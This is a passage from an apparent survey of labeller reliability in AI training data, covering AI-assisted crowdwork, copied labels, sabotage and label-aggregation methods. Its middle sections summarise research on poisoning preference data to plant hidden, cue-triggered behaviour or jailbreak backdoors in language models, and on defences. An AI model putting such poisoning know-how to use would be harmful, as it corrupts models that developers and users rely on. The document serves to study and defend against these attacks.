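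The low figure is compatible with the estimate that a third of people used AI for summaries, because Gordon's study looked for agents that answer on their own, while the summary studies looked for people who get help from AI. A developer that hires contractors by name is probably more exposed to people who get help than to agents, since those people have genuine accounts and qualifications.

### Detecting and discouraging AI use in written answers

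Researchers who notice AI use mostly rely on how the text reads. Of the 44 in the survey, 28 mentioned an AI-like style and 28 unusually fast work. Other signs were overly fluent or generic answers (19), close similarity between different workers' answers (14) and leftover formatting marks (14). Only five used an automatic detector, while nine learned of it from the workers. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, a colleague of Xu's first became suspicious because the answers had few typos, ran longer than usual and were oddly nice.

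These signs are hard to turn into a reliable test. Veselovsky's classifier was about 99% accurate on held-out summaries in 2023, but it was trained on human answers to the same task from before ChatGPT and on examples from the model that workers were most likely to use. A developer with a new task usually has neither kind of data. In the same project, GPTZero, a detector not built for the task, recognised only six of ten ChatGPT summaries. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from later research that detectors are still much less accurate on paraphrased text and on text written partly by a person and partly with a model.

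Prevention helps somewhat. In the July 2023 experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers received a direct request not to use AI, and others an indirect request to write in their own words. The researchers also made copying harder by showing the text as an image or disabling copy and paste. The classifier estimated how many workers in each group used AI:

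| | No obstacle | Text as an image | No copy and paste |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either obstacle cut estimated use by almost half. Each group had only about 80 people, so small differences between them mean little. The obstacles are also easier to get around now that chatbots can read images and some tools work without copying and pasting.

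Both measures have drawbacks. Disabling copy and paste removes one of the best clues to who used AI. Among summaries that the classifier marked as human, those from workers who had received a direct request kept fewer of the important keywords. AI-written summaries kept more of them (40%, compared with 31% for human ones) but resembled each other much more. Allowing AI might therefore suit a developer who wants accurate summaries, but it wouldn't suit one who wants to know how people write.

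Many researchers still use precautions that address a different problem. Of the 31 surveyed researchers who had noticed AI use and taken precautions, 21 gave warnings and 19 used attention checks, which Westwood's agent almost never failed. Some respondents recommended fair pay, meaningful tasks and enough time. Those changes would remove motives like that of the retail expert who turned to chatbots when her target times shrank.

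Researchers also disagree about what to do with suspect answers. Twenty-five of the 44 excluded them, 12 kept them but flagged them, 11 set them aside for separate analysis and six kept them without special treatment (some did more than one). Flagging suspect answers is safer than deleting them when the only evidence is their style, because the developer can train with and without them and compare the results.

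### When the label is only a click

Style gives no clue when a labeller chooses A or B. Copying can still leave a trace, because people who copy the same model make the same mistakes. Suppose that three labellers answer questions with two possible answers, each is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently. A majority vote is then right 89.6% of the time. If they all copy one model that is also right 80% of the time, the majority is no better than the model:

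| Labellers | Average agreement between two | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three work independently | 68% | 89.6% |
| Two copy, one works independently | 79% | 80% |
| All three copy | 100% | 80% |

When labellers copy a model's answers, their agreement rises as the labels get worse. If two of three labellers copy, they outvote the third whenever that person disagrees with the model. The independent labeller agrees with the others 68% of the time, while each copier's average agreement with the other two is 84%. A developer who dismissed the labeller with the lowest agreement would lose the only person labelling independently.

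Copying a model's answers can raise accuracy. If the model were right 95% of the time, three labellers who copied it would be more accurate than three who worked independently. But the developer would have paid three times for one answer it could have got directly from the model, and the three matching labels would make that answer look better supported than it was.

Copying can do more harm to preference judgements, because the model's choice replaces a range of opinions. Suppose 60% of people prefer A, and a third of labellers copy a model that always chooses A. The share of labels for A rises to 73%, and the score gap that a reward model should learn grows from 0.41 to 1.01. If the model always chooses B instead, A's share falls to 40%, giving B a majority that random clicking could not have caused. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that openly showing people a model's suggestions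 also moved their labels towards the model's, so this kind of shift can happen without blind copying.

### Scoring labels against a model's answers

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for labels copied from a language model that doesn't need the right answers. It extends a form of peer scoring that subtracts chance matches. The developer asks a language model the same questions and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, the method calculates how often two labellers' answers to the same question match and subtracts how often their answers to different questions match. It then averages the results over the groups, giving larger groups more weight.

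A labeller who always copies the model gives the same answer to every question in a group. That answer matches other people's answers to the same question no more often than it matches their answers to different questions, so the copier scores zero. Careful labellers score higher because they sometimes notice the same mistakes by the model.

In the earlier example, with people and the model each right 80% of the time and A and B equally often correct, the scores would be:

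| Pair of labellers | Ordinary peer score | Score within the model's groups |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful people | 18 points | 11.5 points |
| One careful person, one copier | 18 points | 0 points |
| Two copiers | 50 points | 0 points |

This works perfectly only if the developer and the copiers get identical answers from the model. If the copiers use a different model whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the developer's model, a copier paired with a careful person scores 11.5 points, the same as another careful person would. Two copiers paired together score 43.5 points. Real models share some mistakes, so the result usually lies between the cases of identical answers and unrelated mistakes. Zhang, Pang and colleagues found that the test works best when the developer uses the same model as the copiers.

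They tested it on comments labelled for toxicity and on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, replacing some of the original labellers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. The researchers measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen original labeller would score higher than a randomly chosen cheater, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the comparisons, the method averaged 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary peer scoring and 0.65 for plain agreement. On the three kinds of toxicity label, the method beat ordinary peer scoring by only 0.01 or 0.02.

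A figure of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to review, but too low to justify dismissals, because the cheater would score higher than the original labeller in 15% of such pairs. An honest person whose taste matches the model's also looks like a copier. The simulation was also simpler than real work, because its AI cheaters copied every answer. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that the method may miss people who form their own view and then mix it with the model's.

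Better models may make this kind of test less useful. If the model in the example were right 95% of the time instead of 80%, two careful people would score only 3.4 points, because the model would make few mistakes for them to notice. Labellers in the comparison dataset answered about 180 questions each on average, and chance typically moves a score based on that many answers by 4 or 5 points. The developer would need far more labels from each person to tell careful people from copiers.

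### Choosing the worse answer on purpose

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies and sometimes chose the worst output to sabotage the training. At other times the contractor paid no attention and chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people rated the same kind of material, but said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse" (quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*). This single anonymous account doesn't show how common sabotage is.

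The contractor is probably right that the effect was small, if the sabotage was indiscriminate and everyone contributed equally. Suppose one of 300 labellers reverses every choice on pairs where 80% of people prefer A. The share choosing A falls from 80% to 79.8%. If a tenth of labellers did this, it would fall to 74%, compared with 77% if they clicked at random. Reversing choices therefore lowers the share twice as much as random clicking, but it is also easier to catch, because someone who does it every time will fail almost any set of gold questions. A developer can even learn from labellers who are consistently wrong.

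A saboteur does more damage to the items they label. If two honest labellers are each right 80% of the time, and a third who is equally accurate deliberately gives the opposite of the answer they believe, the majority is right only about 70% of the time, which is less often than one honest labeller working alone.

### How many corrupted labels change a model

Random errors, such as those from random clicking, have to be common before they do much visible damage. They shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse replies long before they reverse its preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in a random share of Anthropic's preference data, then trained reward models on it. They had to swap about 16% of the labels to halve one model's average gap, and about 33% for a larger model. With 10% swapped, the reward model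 picked the better reply only 0.9 percentage points less often, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would probably not have noticed.

Someone who chooses which labels to corrupt needs to corrupt far fewer of them. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier studies in which corrupting 0.5% of preference data was enough to plant a harmful hidden behaviour in a model trained with DPO, and flipping 0.3% of labels was enough to manipulate one. Such small shares can be enough because the rest of the dataset may have little to do with the target. For example, if only 300 of a dataset's 100,000 pairs are about some topic, corrupting 0.3% of the data could corrupt every pair on that topic.

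*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 language models after training them with DPO on preference data, with 3% of one dataset and 5% of another altered. One set of tests tried to make the models mention a particular company or political subject when a cue appeared in the prompt. Averaged over four such targets, the increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80, depending on the model. Without the cue, most models behaved almost normally, so ordinary evaluations could easily miss the change. The effect grew with the share of altered data, and larger models weren't consistently safer.

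These experiments involved changes that most labellers couldn't make. Fu and colleagues changed prompts and, in some tests, replies too, but a labeller who only chooses between two outputs can't change either. Labellers who write prompts or example answers have more influence, as does anyone who supplies a large share of the data. In 2022, Anthropic's roughly 20 most prolific workers each produced about 4% of its data on average, more than the 3% Fu and colleagues altered in one dataset. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting how much of the data, both overall and on any one topic, comes from one person.

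The training method may matter too. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to the corruption it tested, even when assuming that nobody checked the labels. This may be because a method that copes with ordinary disagreement between labellers also resists some deliberate errors. The paper warns that developers could increase the risk by automatically training on feedback from millions of untrusted users.

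### Defences against corrupted preferences

One kind of defence treats corrupted labels as outliers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) adds an adjustable term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each pair, so that the reward model can fit a surprising label without changing its scores. A penalty keeps most of these terms at or near zero. The method combined with DPO outperformed ordinary DPO on both tasks tested. However, a sincere minority opinion can look as surprising as a false label, and this defence would reduce the influence of both.

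Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the false labels at all. They work out in advance how much damage a false label could do on each pair, using the score

s = β × ‖v‖

Here v is the difference between the numerical descriptions of the two outputs, ‖v‖ is its length, and β is the DPO setting that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. In the simplified type of model they analyse, flipping the label changes that pair's contribution to each training step by exactly this amount. The score is the same whichever output the labeller chose, so a saboteur can't lower it by flipping the label. The developer estimates the largest number of labels, K, that someone could have flipped, and removes the K pairs with the highest scores. Another version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

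However, most of the removed labels may be honest. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs and K is 100. The 100 highest scores are all 1, and the next highest is 0.4. Without a defence, 100 false labels can shift the average training step by at most 100 × 1 / 10,000 = 0.01. After the developer removes the top 100 pairs, false labels among the rest can shift it by at most 100 × 0.4 / 9,900, or about 0.004. But removing the pairs can itself shift the step by up to 0.014, according to the limit that Yang and colleagues prove.

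The guaranteed total of 0.018 is therefore worse than the 0.01 for doing nothing. Removing pairs does less harm if they carry much the same information as the others, but the guarantee alone doesn't show that the defence is worthwhile. A developer with no saboteurs would take on that harm without any benefit. Yang and colleagues say that their limits don't predict which method will do best against a particular attack. In their experiments on three preference datasets, removing pairs helped most when the false labels were concentrated on high-scoring pairs. Their tests on more complex models are still preliminary.

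### Misreporting to steer the model

Some labellers may misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them better, without wanting it to fail. Suppose five people want replies of 100, 120, 150, 200 and 250 words, and a developer aims for the average, 164. The person who wants 250 can claim to want 500, which raises the average to 214. In a preference dataset, the same person could choose the longer reply every time, even when they think it is too long.

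*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeller can expect to get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. A weaker version allows a small gain. The paper also measures how much the resulting model benefits labellers on average compared with the best possible model, because a method that ignored everyone's labels would be strategyproof but useless.

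The median is strategyproof in the example. It is 150 words whether the last person asks for 250 or 500, so exaggerating gains that person nothing. But the median does not reflect sincere strong preferences either. If the two people who want the longest replies really wanted 400 and 500 words, the average would rise to 254, while the median would stay at 150.

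## Combining several people's labels

A median works for numbers such as word counts, but most labels are classes or choices. To train on these, developers often combine several people's answers into a single consensus label for each item.

### Majority vote

The simplest way to combine labels is to take the most common answer. This majority vote requires no information about the labellers, and it works well when they are about equally accurate and make mistakes independently. In OpenAI's summarization project, for example, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers more often than a single labeller did.

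Majority voting works badly when labellers' accuracy varies widely. Suppose three people label photographs as either a dog or a wolf, and A is right 90% of the time while B and C are each right 60% of the time. B and C wrongly outvote A on 14.4% of the photographs (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) and correct A's mistakes on only 3.6% (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6). The majority is therefore right 79% of the time, so the developer would get better labels by paying only A.

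Majority vote also needs some labellers to give the same answer, as *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out. Three people who each write a summary will almost never produce a majority.

### Weighting labellers by accuracy

If the developer knows how accurate each person is, they can use probability to find the best weights. A says "dog" for 90% of dogs and 10% of wolves, so that answer is nine times as likely for a photograph of a dog as for one of a wolf. B and C are each right only 60% of the time, so when either says "wolf", that answer is 1.5 times as likely for a wolf as for a dog (0.6/0.4). If dogs and wolves are equally common and mistakes are independent, the developer can multiply these ratios. When A says "dog" and the other two say "wolf", the odds are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 in favour of a dog, a probability of 80%.

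Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote. A labeller who is right with probability a gets the weight

w = ln(a / (1 - a))

The weights are 2.20 for A and 0.41 each for B and C. Since B's and C's weights total only 0.81, A always decides the vote, and the result is right 90% of the time. It would take six people like B, all agreeing, to outvote A. B's and C's labels still help in judging how far to trust the result, because A's answer is right 95% of the time when both agree with it and 80% when both disagree.

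A weighted vote can also be more accurate than the best labeller. If B and C were each right 80% of the time, each would have a weight of 1.39. Together they could outvote A, and the weighted vote would be right 93% of the time.

Agreement between weak labellers is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, a labeller who is right 60% of the time names the right class 13.5 times as often as any particular wrong one. A's ratio is 81, but if B and C name the same class, their combined ratio is 182, so they now outvote A.

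### The Dawid-Skene method

Developers rarely know these accuracies. Gold questions give an estimate, but each person answers only a few of them. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the accuracies and the true labels together, from the labels alone:

1. Give each item its majority label.
2. Treat those labels as true and build a confusion table for each labeller, which records how often they give each answer for each true class. Also record how common each class is.
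3. Use the tables to recompute the probability of each true class for each item. For class k, multiply the share of items in class k by each labeller's probability of giving the answer they gave if k is true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Rebuild the tables with these probabilities, so that a photograph with a 70% chance of showing a dog counts as 0.7 of a dog and 0.3 of a wolf. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

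Suppose A, B and C label 100 photographs, half of them dogs, and their votes fall exactly as accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% predict. The developer sees only the votes:

| Votes | Photographs | Majority label's probability after one round | How often the majority is really right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| A alone disagrees | 18 | 69% | 20% |
| B alone disagrees | 24 | 82% | 90% |
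| C alone disagrees | 24 | 82% | 90% |

A matches the majority label on 82 of the 100 photographs, and B and C match it on 76 each. The majority label is "dog" for 50 photographs and "wolf" for the other 50. In A's confusion table, A labels 41 of those dogs and 9 of those wolves "dog". On the 18 photographs where A disagrees with both B and C, their shared answer has a likelihood ratio of (0.76/0.24)², or 10.0, compared with 0.82/0.18, or 4.6, for A's answer. The majority label therefore still has a 69% probability of being correct.

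One round therefore changes none of the labels, but it lowers the estimated probability that those 18 are correct. When the method rebuilds the tables, it estimates A's accuracy at 78% and the others' at 70%, so A is further ahead than before. The probability that B and C are right then drops to 59%. In the sixth round it drops below 50%, so the method switches to A's answer. With further rounds, the accuracy estimates approach the true values of 90% for A and 60% for B and C.

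Real votes would be noisier than in this example. B and C agree on 52 of the 100 photographs, while two people flipping coins would agree on about 50. The standard error of that count is 5, so 100 photographs are too few to show whether B and C do better than guessing. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 2,500 photographs.

### Labellers who are consistently wrong

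A labeller who calls 90% of dogs wolves and 90% of wolves dogs is as informative as A. When this person says "wolf", the odds are 9 to 1 that the photograph shows a dog. This labeller's weight is -2.20, so the method counts each of their votes as a vote for the opposite answer. Someone who labels by flipping a coin has a weight of zero.

In the earlier example of a saboteur working alongside two honest labellers who are each right 80% of the time, majority vote was right only about 70% of the time. If the method learns to reverse the saboteur's votes, accuracy rises to 90%, the same as with three honest labellers.

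A confusion table records more than accuracy. Someone who labels every photograph "dog" is right about every dog, but their labels provide no information because they also label every wolf "dog". A safety labeller who is reluctant to call replies unsafe might mark 40% of unsafe replies and 2% of safe ones as unsafe. Their "unsafe" label multiplies the odds that a reply is unsafe by 20, while their "safe" label multiplies the odds that it is safe by only 1.6.

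The method can't distinguish the true labels from their reverse using the votes alone, because swapping every true label and turning every good labeller into a bad one fits the data equally well. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry for a related family of models. Starting from majority labels normally selects the version in which most people are right, but if more than half of the labels are wrong, the method will probably settle on the reversed version. Gold questions, whose answers are already known, can prevent this. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) describes a variant of a later method, GLAD, that keeps the known answers fixed while it estimates the rest.

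### Difficulty, effort and comparisons

Dawid and Skene's method uses the same confusion table for every item, so it expects a labeller to do as well on a blurred photograph as on a sharp one. GLAD, published by Whitehill and colleagues in 2009, adds the difficulty of the item:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-ability × ease))

In GLAD, a labeller with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but 62% of the time when the ease is 0.25. Someone with an ability of 0.5 drops from 62% to 53%. Everyone's accuracy approaches 50% as items get harder, but nobody with a positive ability falls below that, so GLAD can't represent an item that fools most competent people. Wullschleger and colleagues prefer the formulas used to analyse exams, which subtract difficulty from ability and so allow the chance of a right answer to fall below 50%.

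MACE, published by Hovy and colleagues in 2013, assumes that a labeller either tries and gives the right answer, or doesn't try and answers out of habit. It resembles the two-state model of effort, except that the habit can favour one answer. If someone tries on 70% of items and otherwise clicks "safe", MACE can learn to treat that person's "unsafe" labels as certain and their "safe" labels as weak evidence. With ten classes, it estimates 10 numbers per labeller, compared with 90 for a full confusion table, but it treats honest mistakes as a lack of effort.

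Crowd-BT, also from 2013, brings reliability into the Bradley-Terry formula for comparisons. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula for labeller s as

P(A chosen) = β_s × σ(rA - rB) + (1 - β_s) × σ(rB - rA)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(-x)), so σ(rA - rB) is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability. A labeller with a β_s of 1 follows the scores, one with 0.5 chooses at random, and one with 0 reverses every preference. On a pair where 80% of attentive people prefer A, a labeller with a β_s of 0.9 chooses A 74% of the time.

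Crowd-BT needs gold questions for its first estimates of reliability. Shejole and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the gap between two replies' scores by the labeller's reliability, a number between -1 and 1. This extends the second effort model described earlier to people who choose the worse reply. They report that the method works well even with large numbers of random and adversarial workers. But it can only compare labellers with one another, because doubling every score gap and halving every reliability leaves the predictions unchanged.

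In a model called FactorBT, a labeller's choice sometimes depends on irrelevant features that the developer has recorded, such as a reply's position on the screen. This is one way to avoid mistaking a habit labellers share for a preference they share, provided the developer has recorded the feature behind the habit.

All three comparison models estimate a separate score for each output, so they need outputs that appear in several comparisons, and typical reward-model data doesn't include these. To use them on such data, a developer would have to have the reward model compute the scores from the text while also estimating the labellers' reliability.

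### How the methods compare on real labels

Wullschleger and colleagues tested these methods on six datasets with known answers. The figures are F1 scores, which are high only when a method finds most of the items in each class and wrongly includes few others. A perfect score is 100.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of similar-looking animals | 5.0 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
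| Music genres | 4.2 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 5.6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Small photographs, many labels | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Small photographs, few labels | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 |

The gains over majority vote range from zero to about 10 points. They are largest for music, where the workers' accuracy varied most. Dawid-Skene does best on the animals, probably because people confuse particular pairs of species, and its confusion tables can record which ones. With 51 labels per photograph, majority vote is already nearly perfect. With only three, Dawid-Skene does slightly worse than majority vote, perhaps because its tables have too many entries to estimate from so little overlap. The differences on the sentence task could be due to chance.

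The better methods' advantage over majority vote grew when the researchers randomised the answers of up to half of the animal labellers. Earlier studies fit this pattern. According to *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a survey of 17 methods found Dawid-Skene generally reliable. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) cites studies in which majority vote beat Dawid-Skene and GLAD with 10 to 20 fairly good labellers. A developer with many similar, competent labellers gains little from weighting their answers.

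Better consensus labels don't always produce a better model. On the animals, a classifier scored 79.8 when trained on majority labels, 81.9 on Dawid-Skene labels and 90.9 on correct labels. On the film reviews, even correct labels raised the score only from 68.8 to 69.7, so something other than label errors was limiting that classifier's score.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a Dawid-Skene model to preference judgements. One of their datasets, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of chatbot replies with four labels each, from 227 people. In their model, the true answer for each pair can be A, B or a tie. The model classed 29% of the pairs as ties, compared with 12% for an unweighted vote. They left out the ties and trained on the remaining pairs with DPO, giving more weight to those on which reliable labellers agreed.

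A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained this way won 38.3% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model, after adjustment for length. With ordinary DPO it won 35.6%, and with the new weighting but no reliability estimates it won 35.8%, so most of the gain came from the estimates. A Qwen model gained only about a percentage point on the same test and lost about a point on a harder one.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gain for Llama on HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its labellers. They used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the labeller, so the gain probably didn't come from knowing individuals better. It may have come partly from dropping more of the close pairs. On MultiPref, dropping the pairs that labellers had marked as low-confidence raised the win rate to only 36.1%, which suggests that the estimates do more than filter out hard cases.

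### Estimating the reliability of users

Chatbot companies also collect preference judgements from users, for example when ChatGPT shows two replies and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted, but nobody pays them to choose carefully. The company can't insert gold questions into their conversations, and because each user judges different pairs, it can't compare their answers to the same question.

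Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two replies from models of different strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, the two-state model of effort gives the chance that a user whose attentiveness is η chooses it:

P(stronger model chosen) = 0.5 + η × (μ - 0.5)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model about 74% of the time, while a random clicker does so about 50% of the time. The method estimates how attentiveness varies across users and then infers each user's level, without using the text of the replies.

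They tested it with 400 simulated users who judged 50 pairs each, and a reward model supplied the attentive choices. They kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a model on their choices with DPO:

| Models that wrote the replies | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, filtered users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 0.98 | 58% | 64% |
| Moderately unequal | 0.74 | 60% | 64% |
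| Same model | 0.50 | 59% | 59% |

The win rates are against the model before this training. When both replies came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because attentive users and random clickers both split evenly between them. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have given 67% in every case.

The choices alone aren't enough to estimate μ, because a μ of 0.6 with fully attentive users predicts the same choices as a μ of 1 with users whose attentiveness is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. With 30 pairs and a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.09, almost as large as the 0.1 difference between μ and 0.5 that the method relies on. A company would need hundreds of expert labels when the models are close in quality.

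Real users would also differ in ways the simulation left out. Someone who prefers the weaker model's shorter replies would look inattentive, as would someone who asks only easy questions that both models answer well. A user who always picks the longer reply would look attentive if the stronger model writes longer replies. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by topic, which would help with the easy questions but not with differences in taste.

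### One label or several

Methods that compare labellers on shared items need several labels for at least some of those items, and the extra labels cost money that could have bought labels for new items. A rough calculation shows when the extra labels are worth buying for training. Suppose a label on a two-way choice is right with probability a and errors are random. The errors multiply the average signal by 2a - 1 and leave the chance variation about the same, so one label is worth roughly (2a - 1)² of a perfect label.

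At 80% accuracy, a single label is worth 0.36 and a majority of three is worth 0.63. Three labels therefore cost three times as much for 1.7 times the value, and the developer does better with single labels on more items. That changes if each new item also costs something to obtain:

| Accuracy of one label | Value of one label | Value of a majority of three | Three labels are better if a new item costs more than |
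|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 labels |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 labels |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.97 | 9 labels |

In 2008, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis similarly found that, for ordinary classifiers, collecting repeated labels can be worthwhile when labels are noisy, especially if new items are expensive to obtain.

For preference data, a prompt from a company's logs and two generated replies cost very little, which favours buying one label per pair. A prompt that took a specialist an hour to write may justify several labels. In practice, developers mostly seem to buy one. *ResponseRank* (2025) used only one of MultiPref's four labels per pair in its training data to imitate typical RLHF data collection.

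The calculation assumes that each new item improves the model as much as the last, which stops being true in large datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs brought almost no improvement, while adding checked pairs did. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found a similar shift when it compared weak labels at an assumed 10 cents each with good ones at $1. Across five binary tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with budgets of up to $64, and buying only good ones worked best above about $1,000. Neither project tested repeated labels from the same people, but both suggest that quality matters more as the dataset grows.

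A developer can also vary the number of labels per item, as ImageNet's developers did, and stop collecting labels for an item once they are convincing enough. In simulations with accurate labellers, *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) used this method to label about 50% more images on the same budget.

Studies of human evaluation, where people rate the outputs of finished systems, disagree about repeated ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on half as many. For average scores, this follows from the variance. With N items and K ratings per item,

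variance of the average = V_items/N + V_ratings/(N × K)

Here V_items is the variance between items and V_ratings is the variance between ratings of the same item. If the budget fixes N × K, only the first term depends on how the developer divides the budget, and that term shrinks as the number of items grows.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found, however, that as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible on the same budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also favours more responses per item, and measures that reflect how the answers are distributed. The choice of measure probably explains much of the conflict. One rating per item is enough for an average score, but it can't show what most people think of a particular item or how divided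 they are.

The evidence therefore favours collecting one label for most items in a large training set if the items are cheap, and several labels for costly items, very noisy items and the test set. A developer can also estimate labellers' reliability from the random sample suggested earlier for measuring disagreement. For Dawid-Skene, at least three people should label each item in that sample, because when only two people disagree, their labels don't show which of them is wrong.

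### When these methods fail

Dawid-Skene and its successors generally assume that, given the true label, labellers make mistakes independently of one another. Suppose three of five labellers always choose the longer reply, the other two are right 90% of the time, and the longer reply is better in 60% of pairs. The majority label is then always the longer reply, so the method estimates that the three are 100% accurate and the other two are 58% accurate. Its consensus labels are right 60% of the time, and further rounds of estimation won't change them. Labellers who copy their answers from the same model cause the same problem.

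Estimates are also unreliable for people who have given few labels. If someone is right 70% of the time, an estimate from ten items with known answers has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Estimates one standard error too low and too high, 56% and 84%, would give this person weights of 0.24 and 1.66. In MultiPref, Huang and colleagues found that the labellers with extremely low reliability scores were mainly those who had labelled very few pairs. Removing people for low scores based on a few items would mostly remove newcomers. Pulling each estimate towards the average until the person has labelled more items reduces the problem.

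The assumption that each item has one true label is hardest to defend for preferences. Suppose four labellers prefer concise replies and three prefer detailed ones, and each follows that preference 90% of the time on pairs with one reply of each kind. The three who prefer detailed replies agree with the majority label on only 35% of these pairs, so the method gives them negative weights in the first round. From then on, it counts their votes for a detailed reply as evidence for the concise one. It ends up assigning a probability close to 1 that concise replies are better, even though the labellers are split 4 to 3.

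Huang and colleagues say their "true preference" is a statistical summary and isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the calculation still treats people who depart from it as less reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues question whether combining conflicting answers recovers a true signal. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability scores may be biased against people with valid minority views.

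A reward model can carry this false certainty into training. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined reward models trained on MultiPref's majority labels and found that they scored one response above the other by about as much on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

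## Telling carelessness from real disagreement

To avoid false certainty, a developer has to find out why labellers disagreed. Suppose ten labellers compare two chatbot replies, and six choose A while four choose B. They may hold different views, or they may have no settled view and choose differently from day to day. Some may not have read the replies.

One round of votes can't show whether people hold different views or choose inconsistently. If 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B, two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. They agree just as often if everyone chooses afresh each time, with a 60% chance of choosing A. The developer can tell these cases apart by asking the same people again. People with fixed views all repeat their answers, while people who choose afresh repeat them only 52% of the time.

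### Asking the same people again

Real labellers usually fall between these extremes. Suppose two people disagree 48% of the time, and one person asked twice changes their answer 10% of the time. If people don't remember their first answers, instability accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the labels (10/48), and lasting differences between people account for the rest.

Researchers seldom collect the repeats needed for this calculation. According to Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec's *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a computational linguistics archive report such a check. One of the ten researchers they interviewed doubted that anyone had ever done it.

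Repeating items costs money, and there is no agreed rule for how long to wait before showing one again. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) warns that repeats can also make labellers careless or lead them to relax their standards as they tire. It proposes instead checking whether a labeller's comparisons are consistent with each other. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. This check is less sensitive than repeats, because someone clicking at random breaks the rule on only a quarter of such triples but contradicts themselves on half of repeated pairs. It also can't detect carelessness when labellers rank outputs, as InstructGPT's contractors did, because a ranking can't contain this kind of contradiction.

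How consistently people repeat their own labels depends on the task. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the same pairs of model responses again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) found much less stability when two people re-rated how subjective some texts were. In the second round, they agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.678) more than either agreed with their own first ratings. Their ratings changed most on the texts they had disagreed about most in the first round. Some of that change would occur with any noisy ratings, because the most disputed texts include those where someone's first rating was unusually far from their normal view.

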